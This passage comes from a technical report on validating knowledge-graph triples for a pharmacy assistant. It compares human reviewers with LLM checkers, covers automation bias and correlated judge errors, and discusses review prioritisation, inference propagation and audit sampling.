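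GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each made the automatic judgements. Each model received the triples in batches of 100, without the source papers, and judged every batch three times. For workflows that include a language model, the table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Rare" triples are those that came from few papers.

| Workflow | Simulated experts: precision / recall / F1 (%) | Human checks | Recruited reviewers: precision / recall / F1 (%) | Human checks |
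|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filters only | 75 / 79 / 77 | 0 | 73 / 77 / 75 | 0 |
| 1. People judge every triple, without filters | 88 / 87 / 87 | 3,600 | 77 / 55 / 64 (estimate) | 600 |
| 2. People judge every triple that passes the filters | 93 / 71 / 81 | 1,800 | 81 / 42 / 56 | 300 |
| 3. People judge only the rare triples that pass | 83 / 77 / 80 | 600 | 77 / 67 / 72 | 100 |
| 4. People judge the rare triples that pass, and the model judges the common ones | 87 / 69 / 77 | 600 | 81 / 57 / 67 | 100 |
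| 5. The model rechecks the statistical filter's decisions on rare triples, and people settle disagreements | 78 / 86 / 82 | 444 | 75 / 83 / 79 | 75 |
| 6. The model rechecks only that filter's rejections, and people settle disagreements | 75 / 87 / 81 | 324 | 73 / 84 / 78 | 50 |
| 7. The model judges every triple that passes the filters | 81 / 69 / 75 | 0 | 80 / 63 / 71 | 0 |
| 8. The model rechecks the statistical filter's decisions on rare triples and has the final word | 74 / 87 / 80 | 0 | 74 / 85 / 79 | 0 |
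| 9. The model judges every triple, without filters | 61 / 85 / 71 | 0 | 61 / 81 / 69 | 0 |

The estimate for workflow 1 comes from the 333 triples that the recruited reviewers actually judged.

Having simulated experts judge everything gave the best F1, 87%, but took 3,600 checks. Having them settle only the disagreements between the model and the statistical filter gave 82% with 444 checks, slightly better than the 81% from having them judge all 1,800 triples that passed the filters.

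However, F1 does not show a difference that would matter to a pharmacy. When people only settled disagreements between two automatic judges, 22% of the accepted triples were false, compared with 7% when people judged everything the filters passed. When people only settle disagreements, they never see a false triple that both judges accept.

With recruited reviewers, the all-human workflows scored below the existing filters on F1, mainly because the reviewers rejected many true triples. The best mixed workflow, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 79% with 75 human checks, and its fully automatic version reached the same score with none. With GPT-4o, both versions reached 77%. With Llama 3.3, the mixed version reached 78% and the automatic one 77%. Tsaneva and colleagues caution that the automatic version's result with Claude may not hold elsewhere.

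### Why the simulation flatters people

The simulated reviewers did well partly because their own votes helped determine the answers they were scored against. An expert in a panel of three is marked wrong only when both colleagues vote the other way. If two of the three make the same mistake, it counts as the correct answer.

This advantage can be large. If all three experts decided by tossing a coin, each would be outvoted only when the other two both disagreed with them, which would happen 25% of the time. Each expert would therefore match the majority 75% of the time, whereas an outsider tossing a coin would match it 50% of the time.

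The recruited reviewers had no such advantage, but their scores may understate their accuracy. Some of their rejections were probably reasonable disagreements with the senior experts, since a claim like "support vector machines outperform decision trees" holds in some papers and not in others. They also had less experience, which Tsaneva and colleagues suggest as one explanation for the gap, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of inexperience from that of reasonable disagreement.

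### From published scores to reviewer error

Precision and recall describe the graph after review, which depends on the filters as well as the reviewers. The reviewers' error rates have to be calculated from how precision and recall changed with review. This is possible for Workflow 2 because people judged every triple that passed the filters.

For the recruited reviewers, the calculation goes as follows:

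1. The filters passed 300 triples with a precision of 73%, so about 219 were true and 81 false.
2. Review lowered recall from 77% to 42%. The reviewers therefore kept 42/77 of the true triples, or about 119, and rejected about 45% of them.
3. Precision after review was 81%. If 119 true triples make up 81% of the accepted ones, the reviewers accepted about 147 in all, of which 28 were false.
4. They therefore accepted 28 of the 81 false triples, or about 35%.

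The same calculation for the simulated experts gives a wrong-acceptance rate of about 20% and a wrong-rejection rate of about 10%. All these results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Rounding alone could put the recruited reviewers' wrong-acceptance rate anywhere from 32% to 37%, and the simulated experts' from 18% to 23%.

In workflow 7 a language model judged the same triples, so its error rates can be derived in the same way. In the second experiment GPT-4o, the strictest of the three models, had a precision of 85% and a recall of 59%. It accepted about 37% of the false triples, much like the recruited reviewers, but rejected only about 23% of the true ones. GPT-4o judged the triples from memory, while the reviewers could read the papers.

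The next table applies the three sets of error rates to the pharmacy's 7,500 true and 2,500 false candidates.

| Reviewer | False triples accepted | True triples rejected | Approved facts | Share of approved facts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated experts | 20% (500) | 10% (750) | 7,250 | about 7% |
| Recruited reviewers | 35% (875) | 45% (3,375) | 5,000 | about 18% |
| GPT-4o | 37% (925) | 23% (1,725) | 6,700 | about 14% |

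Without review, 25% of the facts would be wrong. Reviewers like the simulated experts would remove most of the errors while rejecting a modest number of true facts. Reviewers like the recruited ones would reject 5,000 triples, two-thirds of them true, and more than one in six of the facts they approved would still be wrong.

A pharmacist comparing a dose with a drug label has a clearer task than a computer scientist deciding whether one method "uses" another, so pharmacists' error rates may well be lower. Professional databases give some reason to expect this. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?* reports that online databases contain wrong drug targets, species and measurements, but infrequently. It also warns that even a few errors could undermine research that depends on the data. The pharmacy should measure its own reviewers' error rates before relying on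 either row of the table.

Adding reviewers helps more when the reviewers are good. Suppose three people judge each triple and the majority decides. If their mistakes were independent, the share of wrong facts would fall from about 7% to 3% with the simulated experts' error rates, but only from about 18% to 14% with the recruited reviewers'. Real reviewers share some misunderstandings, so the actual gain would be smaller. A pharmacy with weak reviewers would probably gain more from better guidelines and training than from extra reviewers.

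### Automatic checkers measured against people

The models in these experiments date from 2024. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) shows how much the results depend on the threshold for acceptance. Adam and Kliegr gave Llama 3 70B a biomedical triple and a passage, and counted the triple as confirmed only if the model found direct proof. Half of the 3,438 triples were true.

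The model reached a precision of 88% and a recall of 44%, meaning it rejected 56% of the true triples and accepted about 6% of the false ones. The false triples were made by altering true ones, so they may have been easier to spot than real extraction errors. A pharmacy could use such a strict checker to find triples that are safe to approve quickly, but a person would need to review the rest.

More recent studies usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

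kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance can lower kappa sharply when almost all the answers are alike. In a made-up example from Lamichhane and Yue, three graders score four triples and differ by only a point or so on three of them. Their large disagreement on the fourth is enough to bring the agreement score down to −0.32.

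In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human annotators judged whether quoted passages supported 1,000 triples from climate papers. The model agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.640 to 0.700) about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.616 to 0.689).

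The model also matched the annotators' majority vote on 97.7% of the 1,000 triples, but it may still have missed a large share of the unsupported ones. The agreement figures imply that only about 60 to 80 triples lacked support. If the model accepted an unsupported triple in all 23 disagreements, it missed around a third of them. The real share could be much lower, since some disagreements were probably supported triples that the model rejected.

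Results are weaker where the text needs interpretation. Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Reception*, extracted triples from medieval Jewish commentaries that hint at mystical teachings without explaining them. Two specialists judged 147 triples and barely agreed on which were correct, with a kappa of 0.18. On the 60 triples where they agreed, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.35 with their shared verdict and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.04. Miller and colleagues therefore use the model's scores to compare graphs, not to measure accuracy.

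The choice of checker also matters in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which compares two biotechnology students with two language models as checkers of 100 answers about biomedical claims, weighted toward difficult cases. One model's ratings rarely matched either student's on whether the verdict was right, but they matched more often on safety.

A search engine can help a checker only if the checker searches well. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own search queries and labelled 1.7% and 1.4% of triples false. Llama 4 Scout used fixed queries and labelled 19.9% false. It never used the label "plausible", which the other two gave to 19.2% and 11.7% of triples. A checker that cannot find evidence for a fact may conclude that the fact is false, and in a pharmacy this would remove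 true warnings.

Automatic checking is much cheaper than human review. In the climate project, all the automatic checks cost about 1% as much as extracting the triples. The pharmacy can therefore afford to run a checker on every candidate triple, but deciding how far to rely on it is harder. A sensible first test would be to run the checker on a few hundred triples that experienced pharmacists have already judged, including enough false ones to show how many it misses.

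### Why reviewers make mistakes

Some mistakes start with missing context. Curators in the Reactome test had to consult other databases because the model had proposed some interactions without a supporting publication. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?* traces database errors to mistakes that curators copied faithfully from a paper and to slips they made while transcribing it, sometimes because the paper was unclear. A full label on the screen helps with transcription slips, but not when the label itself is wrong.

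Limited expertise has a similar effect, because the reviewer may not realise that something is missing. The doctoral researchers could open the papers behind a triple, but they disagreed with the senior experts far more often than the senior experts disagreed with each other. A junior pharmacist might know that two drugs interact but not that the interaction matters only at high doses.

Even specialists have trouble with ambiguous relations. In the medieval commentaries, the experts found errors in 44% of triples with the relation "symbolizes" and 33% with "corresponds to", but only 12% with the vaguer "associated with". Two automatic checkers also disagreed mostly about the name of the relation, which accounted for 61% of their disagreements, while entirely invented connections accounted for only 12%. The annotators who checked MAGG's triples likewise agreed less often on the relation than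 on the entities.

Reviewers agree more easily on vaguer relations, but these are less useful to an assistant. For example, (ciprofloxacin, associated with, myasthenia gravis) could mean that the drug treats the disease or worsens it. The pharmacy would do better to keep precise relations and give each one a written definition with examples. The definitions need to distinguish "contraindicated in" from "use with caution in", for instance, because drug labels use both warnings.

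Fatigue builds up during long stretches of similar decisions. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A pharmacist with 94 hours of triples to check should therefore work in short sessions, with the riskiest facts at the start.

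Reviewers also miss errors more often when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a triple is a different task, but the finding suggests that if a pharmacy improves its extraction program until only 1% of candidates are false, reviewers will get used to clicking "approve" and may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

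One remedy is to mix known false triples into the queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This keeps errors from becoming too rare and measures each reviewer's accuracy. The planted triples need a hidden mark in the database so the system can remove any that a reviewer approves.

### Deference to a machine's verdict

Reviewers who see a program's verdict may accept it without enough thought, a tendency known as automation bias. Tsaneva and colleagues give this risk as a reason not to have people check every one of a model's judgements. They did not test it, but experiments in medicine have.

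The study closest to the pharmacy case is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), in which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs in a simulated system. Correct warnings helped the students avoid mistakes. But when the software failed to flag a problem, they missed it more often than when they had no warning software. They also followed false warnings more than half the time.

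Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

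Assistance can still make review faster and more accurate overall. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three doctors and a medical student extracted information from patients' records. Working by hand, they took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient and got 68% of the entries right. When they corrected a language model's answers, with the relevant text highlighted in the original notes, they took 3.6 minutes and got 89% right. The gains were largest where the information was scattered across many notes.

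The study did not measure what happened when the model was wrong, so the clinicians may still have deferred to some of its errors. The task also favoured the model, because finding a detail in hundreds of notes is hard for a person and a highlighted passage makes it easy. A pharmacist who already has the right label open has less to gain from a highlighted passage.

A rough calculation shows when a checker stops helping reviewers and starts making them less accurate. Suppose that pharmacists working alone accept 20% of the 2,500 false triples, or 500. The pharmacy then adds a checker that correctly flags 2,000 of the false triples and wrongly marks the other 500 as fine. If the pharmacists accept 5% of the flagged triples and half of the missed ones, wrong acceptances fall to 350, of which 250 are triples the checker missed. If deference to the checker raises acceptance of the missed triples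 to 80%, the total returns to 500, the same as without the checker.

The best-supported way to reduce automation bias is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in others they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. However, people liked them less, and the benefit was greater for those who generally enjoy effortful thinking.

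This supports hiding the checker's verdict until the pharmacist has decided, although this loses some of the time saved. A compromise is to highlight the relevant passage from the start but withhold the verdict, so the pharmacist spends less time searching but still makes the judgement. When the pharmacist and the checker disagree, the pharmacist should have to record a reason before changing the original decision. The log should keep both answers so the pharmacy can see how often pharmacists change theirs to match the checker. If they nearly always do, including on planted triples where the checker is wrong, their approval adds little protection.

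## Choosing which facts to review when time is short

Even at the film annotators' pace, reading all 10,000 candidate triples would take the pharmacy about 94 hours. If it can spare only 20 hours, a pharmacist who works through the list drug by drug would read only about 2,100 of them.

The pharmacy first has to decide what happens to the unread triples, because that determines which ones the pharmacist should read first. If unread triples go into the graph anyway, the pharmacist should start with those most likely to be false or to cause harm. If they stay out, an unread false triple does no damage, and the pharmacist should start with triples that are probably true and that customers often need. The pharmacy could also mix the two policies by rejecting the least plausible triples unread, approving the safest automatically, and using the 20 hours to review the rest.

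### What each way of choosing misses

Reviewing everything in 20 hours would leave about seven seconds per triple, too little time to open the label. A hurried reviewer would miss errors, and the provenance would show a pharmacist's approval for facts that nobody had properly checked.

The usual alternative is to start with the facts that a program is least sure about. *PairAudit* (2026) uses this method as its baseline, though for checking labels rather than facts. Reviewers begin with the least confident predictions and stop when the budget runs out. Errors that the program is sure about are at the end of the queue, so nobody reviews them.

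Errors can be common even among answers with high confidence scores. One way to get a confidence score is to ask a model the same question many times and measure how often it repeats its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this method on difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, the model was highly consistent 77% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

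Reading only doubtful facts also takes longer per fact, because they are scattered across many drugs. At 70 seconds each, the pharmacist might read only about 1,030 in 20 hours. If a quarter of the facts are false, going drug by drug would find about 530 false ones in the same time. Reading only doubtful facts would find more if over half of them were false.

The pharmacy could instead run two or more automatic checkers and read only the triples on which they disagree. False triples that all the checkers accept would then pass without human review, as they did in the experiments by Tsaneva and colleagues. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models agree on a wrong answer. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the answer key. The models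 were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. The sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so the error rate on drug labels may be lower.

The models made many of the same mistakes. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Using better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

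Suppose the pharmacy uses two checkers that each accept 20% of its 2,500 false triples. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same 100. With the correlation Kohli measured, both would accept about 256, and no pharmacist would see any of them.

Finally, the pharmacy could start with the facts that would do the most harm if they were wrong. This misses errors in less dangerous facts, however many there are, and it works only if the pharmacy judges harm correctly. A false permission is usually more dangerous than a false warning, so relations such as "treats" and "can be taken with" belong near the top of the list, along with "contraindicated in". A program that ranks facts by how alarming their relations sound would put (simvastatin, can be taken with, amlodipine) near the bottom.

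Whichever method the pharmacy picks, it will also need to check a random sample of the unread facts, because reviewing the queue doesn't show what was left out of it.

### Combining doubt, harm and ease of repair

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine several of these considerations into one score:

review value = chance of error × ease of repair × harm / cost of review

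They tested it on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. The budget allowed 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers would go unread under any ranking. Ranking by chance of error alone left 60.5% of them unread, and ranking by review value left 60.0%.

The difference came from which errors each queue contained. The ordinary queue held about 43 wrong answers that the evidence was enough to correct, and the review-value queue held about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with the ordinary queue and 71.6% with the review-value queue. Ranking by harm alone left 97.7% uncorrected, even though that ranking used the answer key to identify the wrong answers.

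However, the review-value queue did not reach any answers that overstated how widely a finding applies. Park and colleagues had set the ease of repairing such errors at 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the pharmacy, these errors would include triples that have lost a dose limit or a patient's age. The queue also left more total harm uncorrected than the ordinary queue, because it ranked errors that were easy to fix above serious ones.

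The experiment also gave no credit for removing a wrong answer without correcting it. A pharmacist can reject a false triple even when the correct version is unclear, so how easily a fact can be corrected should matter much less in an approval step.

### When repairing an entity repairs the fact

Sometimes one review can repair several facts. If the extraction program has confused two drugs, correcting the name once changes every triple about that drug. This suggests ranking entities by a simple score:

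entity score = chance that the entity is wrong × number of facts that use it

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* that this score can mislead because correcting an entity repairs a fact only if nothing else in the fact is wrong.

In their example, two entities each appear in one fact and take equal effort to review. The first fact has a 0.6 chance of having both a wrong entity and a wrong relation, and the second has a 0.4 chance of having only a wrong entity. Otherwise, each fact is correct. The simple score ranks the first entity higher, 0.6 to 0.4. But correcting that entity alone can never repair its fact, because the relation is wrong whenever the entity is. The expected number of repaired facts is therefore 0 for the first entity and 0.4 for the second.

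In the pharmacy, suppose a label warns against propranolol in asthma, but the program extracts (propofol, treats, asthma). Both the drug and the relation are wrong, since propofol is an anaesthetic. Correcting only the drug gives (propranolol, treats, asthma), which is still false and more dangerous than the original error because propranolol can trigger an asthma attack. If the program had extracted (propofol, contraindicated in, asthma), correcting the drug would have been enough.

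A better score adds up the chance that the entity is wrong and everything else is right, over all the facts that use the entity. Suppose a drug appears in ten triples and has a 0.3 chance of being wrong. The simple score is 10 × 0.3 = 3. If each triple also has a 0.7 chance of a wrong relation and a 0.1 chance of a wrong second entity, and these errors are independent, the expected number of repairs is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.81. Reviewing one whole triple that is 90% likely to be false would be worth more than reviewing the drug.

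### The test on Re-DocRED

Lin and colleagues tested the scores on Re-DocRED, a collection of documents in which people have marked facts using 96 relations. The 500 development documents contain 17,284 marked facts. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B extracted facts from them, and Qwen did so again with a prompt that made it reason first, for a total of five set-ups. Precision ranged from 0.27 to 0.53, and no set-up found more than 23% of the marked facts. The precision figures leave out the 10% to 19% of extracted facts whose entities did not match any in the answer key.

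A simulation stood in for human reviewers, looking up each error in the answer key and repairing it perfectly. Reviewing a fact fixed everything in it, while reviewing an entity fixed that entity wherever it appeared. Each of these reviews counted as one unit, although some larger changes to shared entities counted as more. The program had to choose all its reviews before seeing any results, and unreviewed facts stayed in the graph.

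The main comparison used graphs that joined facts from many documents, with a review budget equal to 20% of what reviewing every fact would require. Lin and colleagues developed the scores on one set of documents and applied them unchanged to two others. The table shows how many wrong facts remained.

| Documents and extractor | Review single facts only | Simple entity score | Separate error chances multiplied | Joint planning |
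|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, Qwen | 4,057 | 4,251 | 3,987 | 4,005 |
| Test set, GPT-4.1 | 4,908 | 5,137 | 4,827 | 4,845 |
| Second set, Qwen | 4,453 | 4,608 | 4,343 | 4,363 |
| Second set, GPT-4.1 | 4,987 | 5,216 | 4,896 | 4,900 |

Joint planning estimates how likely each combination of errors is within a fact. The simple entity score left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the original errors than joint planning did, and it also did worse than ignoring shared entities. Multiplying the separate chances, as in the pharmacy calculation above, did slightly better than joint planning in all four rows, so a pharmacy would not need the more complicated model.

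The simple score did badly because facts with several errors were common. They made up 28% to 29% of the wrong facts in the joined graphs built from the development documents, usually because a fact had both a wrong link to an entity and a wrong relation. Within single documents the share was at most about 6%, and the choice of score mattered much less. On another collection, DWIE, the simple score again left more errors than reviewing single facts at the 20% budget. Multiplying the chances left 15 fewer errors than reviewing single facts for Qwen but 5 more for GPT-4.1.

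Real reviewers would not repair facts perfectly. Lin and colleagues also calculated results with up to 30% of repairs failing, and the two better methods kept their advantage. The calculations did not include reviewers who introduce new errors.

The answer key is also incomplete. Two language models judged samples of the supposed errors and estimated that 20.5% of Qwen's and 15.8% of GPT-4.1's were facts that the documents support but the human annotators missed. The simulation counts deleting such a fact as a successful repair, when it is a wrong rejection.

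### Why a better score may not help

A second model can improve the ranking by judging whether the document supports each fact. For GPT-4.1's facts, this raised from 0.88 to 0.93 the chance that a randomly chosen wrong fact ranked above a randomly chosen correct one. Whether reviewers then find more errors depends on what was already in their queue. The table shows the results on the development documents when reviewers checked only single facts.

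| Extractor and budget | Facts reviewed | Wrong facts found with the basic score | Wrong facts found with the extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 10% | 869 | 859 | 858 |
| Qwen, 20% | 1,739 | 1,681 | 1,697 |
| Qwen, 30% | 2,608 | 2,441 | 2,489 |
| GPT-4.1, 10% | 844 | 831 | 840 |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | 1,688 | 1,655 | 1,681 |
| GPT-4.1, 30% | 2,532 | 2,437 | 2,518 |

At the 10% budget, 98.8% of the facts in Qwen's queue and 98.5% of those in GPT-4.1's were already wrong. Even a perfect ranking could have added only 10 errors to one queue and 13 to the other. As long as the graph has more wrong facts than reviewers can check,

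largest possible gain = facts reviewed × (1 − share of them that are wrong)

With a larger budget, reviewers get further down the list, where right and wrong facts are more mixed, so the extra check can help more. On the two later sets of documents, it clearly helped GPT-4.1 at the 20% and 30% budgets, but clearly helped Qwen only at 30%.

Cleaner graphs also leave more room for a better score to find additional errors. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts at random until precision reached 0.8, the gain at the 10% budget rose from −1 to about 22 errors for Qwen and from 9 to 56 for GPT-4.1. The pharmacy's graph has a precision of 0.75. If the pharmacy reviews 1,000 triples and finds that 600 are false, a better score could find up to 400 more.

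The extra check is not guaranteed to help, even when there is room for improvement. In one test with GPT-4.1 at the 20% budget, it changed 1,355 decisions about what to review. Of these, 670 helped and 643 did harm, for a net improvement of only 27 errors.

The basic score also had the advantage of being trained on facts already marked right or wrong, which the pharmacy may not have. Without such labels, choosing facts by Qwen's stated confidence caught 2,212 wrong ones at the 30% budget, and choosing them by the second model's verdict alone caught 2,325.

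Rejecting a queue unread discards wrong facts that a reviewer could correct, even when it loses few correct ones. In Qwen's smallest queue, only 10 of the 869 facts were correct. In the GPT-4.1 test at the 20% budget, about a fifth of the successful repairs without the extra check were corrections, and the rest were deletions. With the check, reviewers removed slightly more errors but corrected fewer facts, 288 instead of 345. If the pharmacy wants to recover lost warnings, it should therefore track corrections separately from deletions.

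### When a claim is worth an expert's time

Lin and colleagues fix the budget and ask how best to use it. Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, also ask whether a particular claim is worth an expert's time. GRACE stores claims as sentences rather than triples. It splits a model's answers into individual claims, links them to trusted documents, and assigns higher confidence to claims with closer links. Claims that are neither well supported nor clearly contradicted become candidates for review.

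For each candidate, the system compares two options. Deciding automatically is worth confidence × priority. Asking an expert is worth priority − cost. The expert's option is better when

priority × (1 − confidence) > cost

Suppose a review costs 0.2 on the same scale as the claims' scores. A claim with priority 0.9 and confidence 0.6 scores 0.36, so it goes to an expert. A claim with priority 0.3 and confidence 0.5 scores 0.15, so the system decides without expert review. When the budget is limited, GRACE divides each score by the cost of the review and sends the claims with the highest results to experts first.

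A claim's priority is a weighted sum of its centrality and novelty. Centrality is high when the claim connects many other unresolved claims, so settling it might help settle them. Novelty is high when the claim is far from anything already trusted. Neither measures harm, so a pharmacy would have to add a term for the harm to patients if the claim is wrong.

Even then, the rule would miss mistakes with high confidence scores. A dangerous claim with priority 0.9 and confidence 0.95 scores only 0.045, so it never reaches a pharmacist. For doses and contraindications, requiring review at any confidence level would be safer.

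In the main experiment, a language model acted as the expert for 100 research papers. GRACE began with each paper's abstract and introduction, then added verified claims from the other sections over three rounds. Using the accepted claims, a model went from answering 22% of questions correctly to 49%. When given the full papers instead, it answered only 34% correctly, possibly because they contained more irrelevant text.

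Yi and colleagues then repeated one round on 15 papers with 15 graduate students as the experts. The students gave 354 judgements on 43 claims, with at least five students per claim. The results for 29 of the claims can be compared with the language model's.

| Reviewer | Confirmed | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 11 | 17 | 1 |
| Language model | 10 | 6 | 13 |

The students settled far more claims, but there was no answer key to check their decisions against. They may have understood the papers better than the model did, or they may have rejected claims they should have examined more closely. A high rejection rate is not reassuring by itself, since the doctoral researchers recruited by Tsaneva and colleagues rejected nearly half of the true triples they reviewed.

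The effect on answers was also inconclusive. The system answered 8 of 48 questions correctly before the round and 9 afterwards, whether the students or the model reviewed the facts.

If a reviewer abstains on a true warning, someone else can still approve it, but a rejection removes it. A low abstention rate is therefore good only if the decisions reviewers make instead of abstaining are right. The pharmacy can test this with triples it already knows to be true or false.

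### Inferring some verdicts from others

GRACE's centrality measure reflects an older idea, that one verdict can settle several. Ojha and Talukdar (2017), in *KGEval*, used it to estimate how accurate a graph is without checking every fact. Their example is a graph of eight facts about sport and places, two of them false. A person checks only three:

- (Joe Louis Arena, home stadium of, Red Wings) is true. It follows that the arena is a stadium and the Red Wings are a sports team.
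- (Red Wings, home city, Detroit) is true. A rule says that a team's stadium is in the team's home city, so the arena is in Detroit.
- (Taj Mahal, is a, state) is false. It follows that Detroit is not in a state called Taj Mahal.

These three checks are enough to work out that the graph is 75% accurate. The program repeatedly picks the fact whose verdict would settle the most other facts, sends it to a person to check, then applies the rules again.

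To estimate the accuracy of 1,860 sports facts from NELL, a graph that a program built by reading the web, KGEval needed 140 human checks, compared with 623 for random selection. KGEval's estimate was within 0.5 percentage points of the true accuracy. For 1,386 facts from another graph, Yago, it needed 204 checks instead of 513.

Ojha and Talukdar did not use the graphs' own confidence scores because, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (2016), graphs are often "confidently wrong". They also point out that the inferences run in only one direction, so knowing that the Red Wings are a sports team does not reveal where they play.

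Wrong inferences do less harm in estimating a graph's accuracy than in approving its facts. A few may barely change the overall percentage, but in an approval step each one could allow the model to state a false fact.

### How one wrong approval spreads

Suppose a reference work says that some statins can be taken with the antibiotic clarithromycin. The extraction program drops the word "some", and a hurried pharmacist approves (statins, can be taken with, clarithromycin). A rule that applies facts about a class to all its members then extends the approval to simvastatin, which the UK safety notice lists as contraindicated with clarithromycin. The assistant can now give dangerous advice based on a triple about simvastatin that no pharmacist has read.

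Suppose the pharmacist checks 200 triples, and the verdict on each is used to infer verdicts on nine others. If 5% of the checks are wrong, those 10 mistakes can lead to 100 wrong verdicts among 2,000 facts. Checking all 2,000 individually with the same error rate would also produce about 100 mistakes. But with inference the mistakes come in clusters, and 90 of the 100 concern facts that nobody read. A pharmacist who read the simvastatin triple separately might have noticed the contraindication.

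In NELL, one wrong triple has led to another. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* (2020) describes the nonsensical triple (washington, is taller than, two million people). Because the system treated "Washington" and "DC" as the same thing, it then produced (two million people, is shorter than, dc).

Inference can also go wrong when every approved fact is true. KGEval's rules come from programs that look for patterns in the graph, and the method assumes the rules are true. But the rule that places a stadium in its team's home city would put the New York Giants' stadium in New York, when it is in New Jersey.

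A wrongly merged entity has a similar effect. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Accuracy Powered by Optimized Human-machine Collaboration*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) criticise KGEval for assuming that names always point to the right entities. One of their sample texts describes Briggs Terrace, a historic district in the town of Nevada, Iowa. If a program merged the town with the state of Nevada, a rule about locations could combine two true facts and place the district hundreds of miles away.

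They address this by adding a condition to the rule, so that an inference is made only if both mentions of "Nevada" refer to the same place. They also want people to refine the rules that programs find. With these safeguards, their system still inferred between 20% and 38% of the verdicts on facts in three real graphs. The extra conditions matter because each step in an inference can introduce an error. If an inference depends on two facts and one entity match, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

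GRACE also uses an expert's verdict on one claim to judge others. Once an expert confirms a claim, it becomes trusted evidence, and the system can accept related claims without asking anyone. In the first round of the main experiment, GRACE accepted an average of 3.77 claims per paper this way. Checked against a language model's labels, only 2.4% of the claims GRACE accepted were hallucinations. But Yi and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE gives all its evidence equal weight, including sources that may be out of date. A claim that a tired reviewer confirmed by mistake would count as much as a verified document.

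The facts whose verdicts determine the most other verdicts need the most careful review. Ojha and Talukdar propose assigning reviewers to each fact in proportion to the number of verdicts that depend on it, although they did not build this into KGEval. In the pharmacy, two people could check every triple about a whole class of drugs. The provenance of an inferred triple should name the rule and the approved facts used to infer it, so that if one of these is wrong, the pharmacy can find everything that depends on it.

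For dangerous relations, the pharmacy could use inference only to decide which facts to review next. If an approved fact implies that two drugs are safe together and a candidate fact contradicts this, both should move to the top of the queue. The pharmacist then reads the sources before either fact reaches a customer.

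## Estimating from a sample how accurate the approved graph is

Some of the pharmacy's approved facts will still be false after review. The review log cannot show how many, because a missed error looks like any other approved fact. To estimate how many errors remain, the pharmacy needs an audit, in which someone draws a random sample from the approved graph and rechecks each fact in it without seeing the earlier decision.

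Facts sent to reviewers because they looked doubtful cannot serve as this sample. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 candidates are false, and a checker sends pharmacists the 1,000 most doubtful, of which 600 turn out to be false. Applying that rate to all 10,000 would suggest 6,000 false facts. After the pharmacists remove the 600, another 1,900 remain among the 9,000 facts that nobody read, and the pharmacists cannot calculate that number from their results. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) note in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that error-detection programs help people correct a dataset, but a sample chosen that way can give a biased estimate of its quality.

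The audit sample should therefore come from the whole approved graph, including facts that a rule approved automatically or inferred from other facts.

### How many facts to check

What Gao and colleagues call a graph's accuracy is, for an approved graph, its precision. To estimate it within a chosen margin from independently sampled facts, auditors need to check

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

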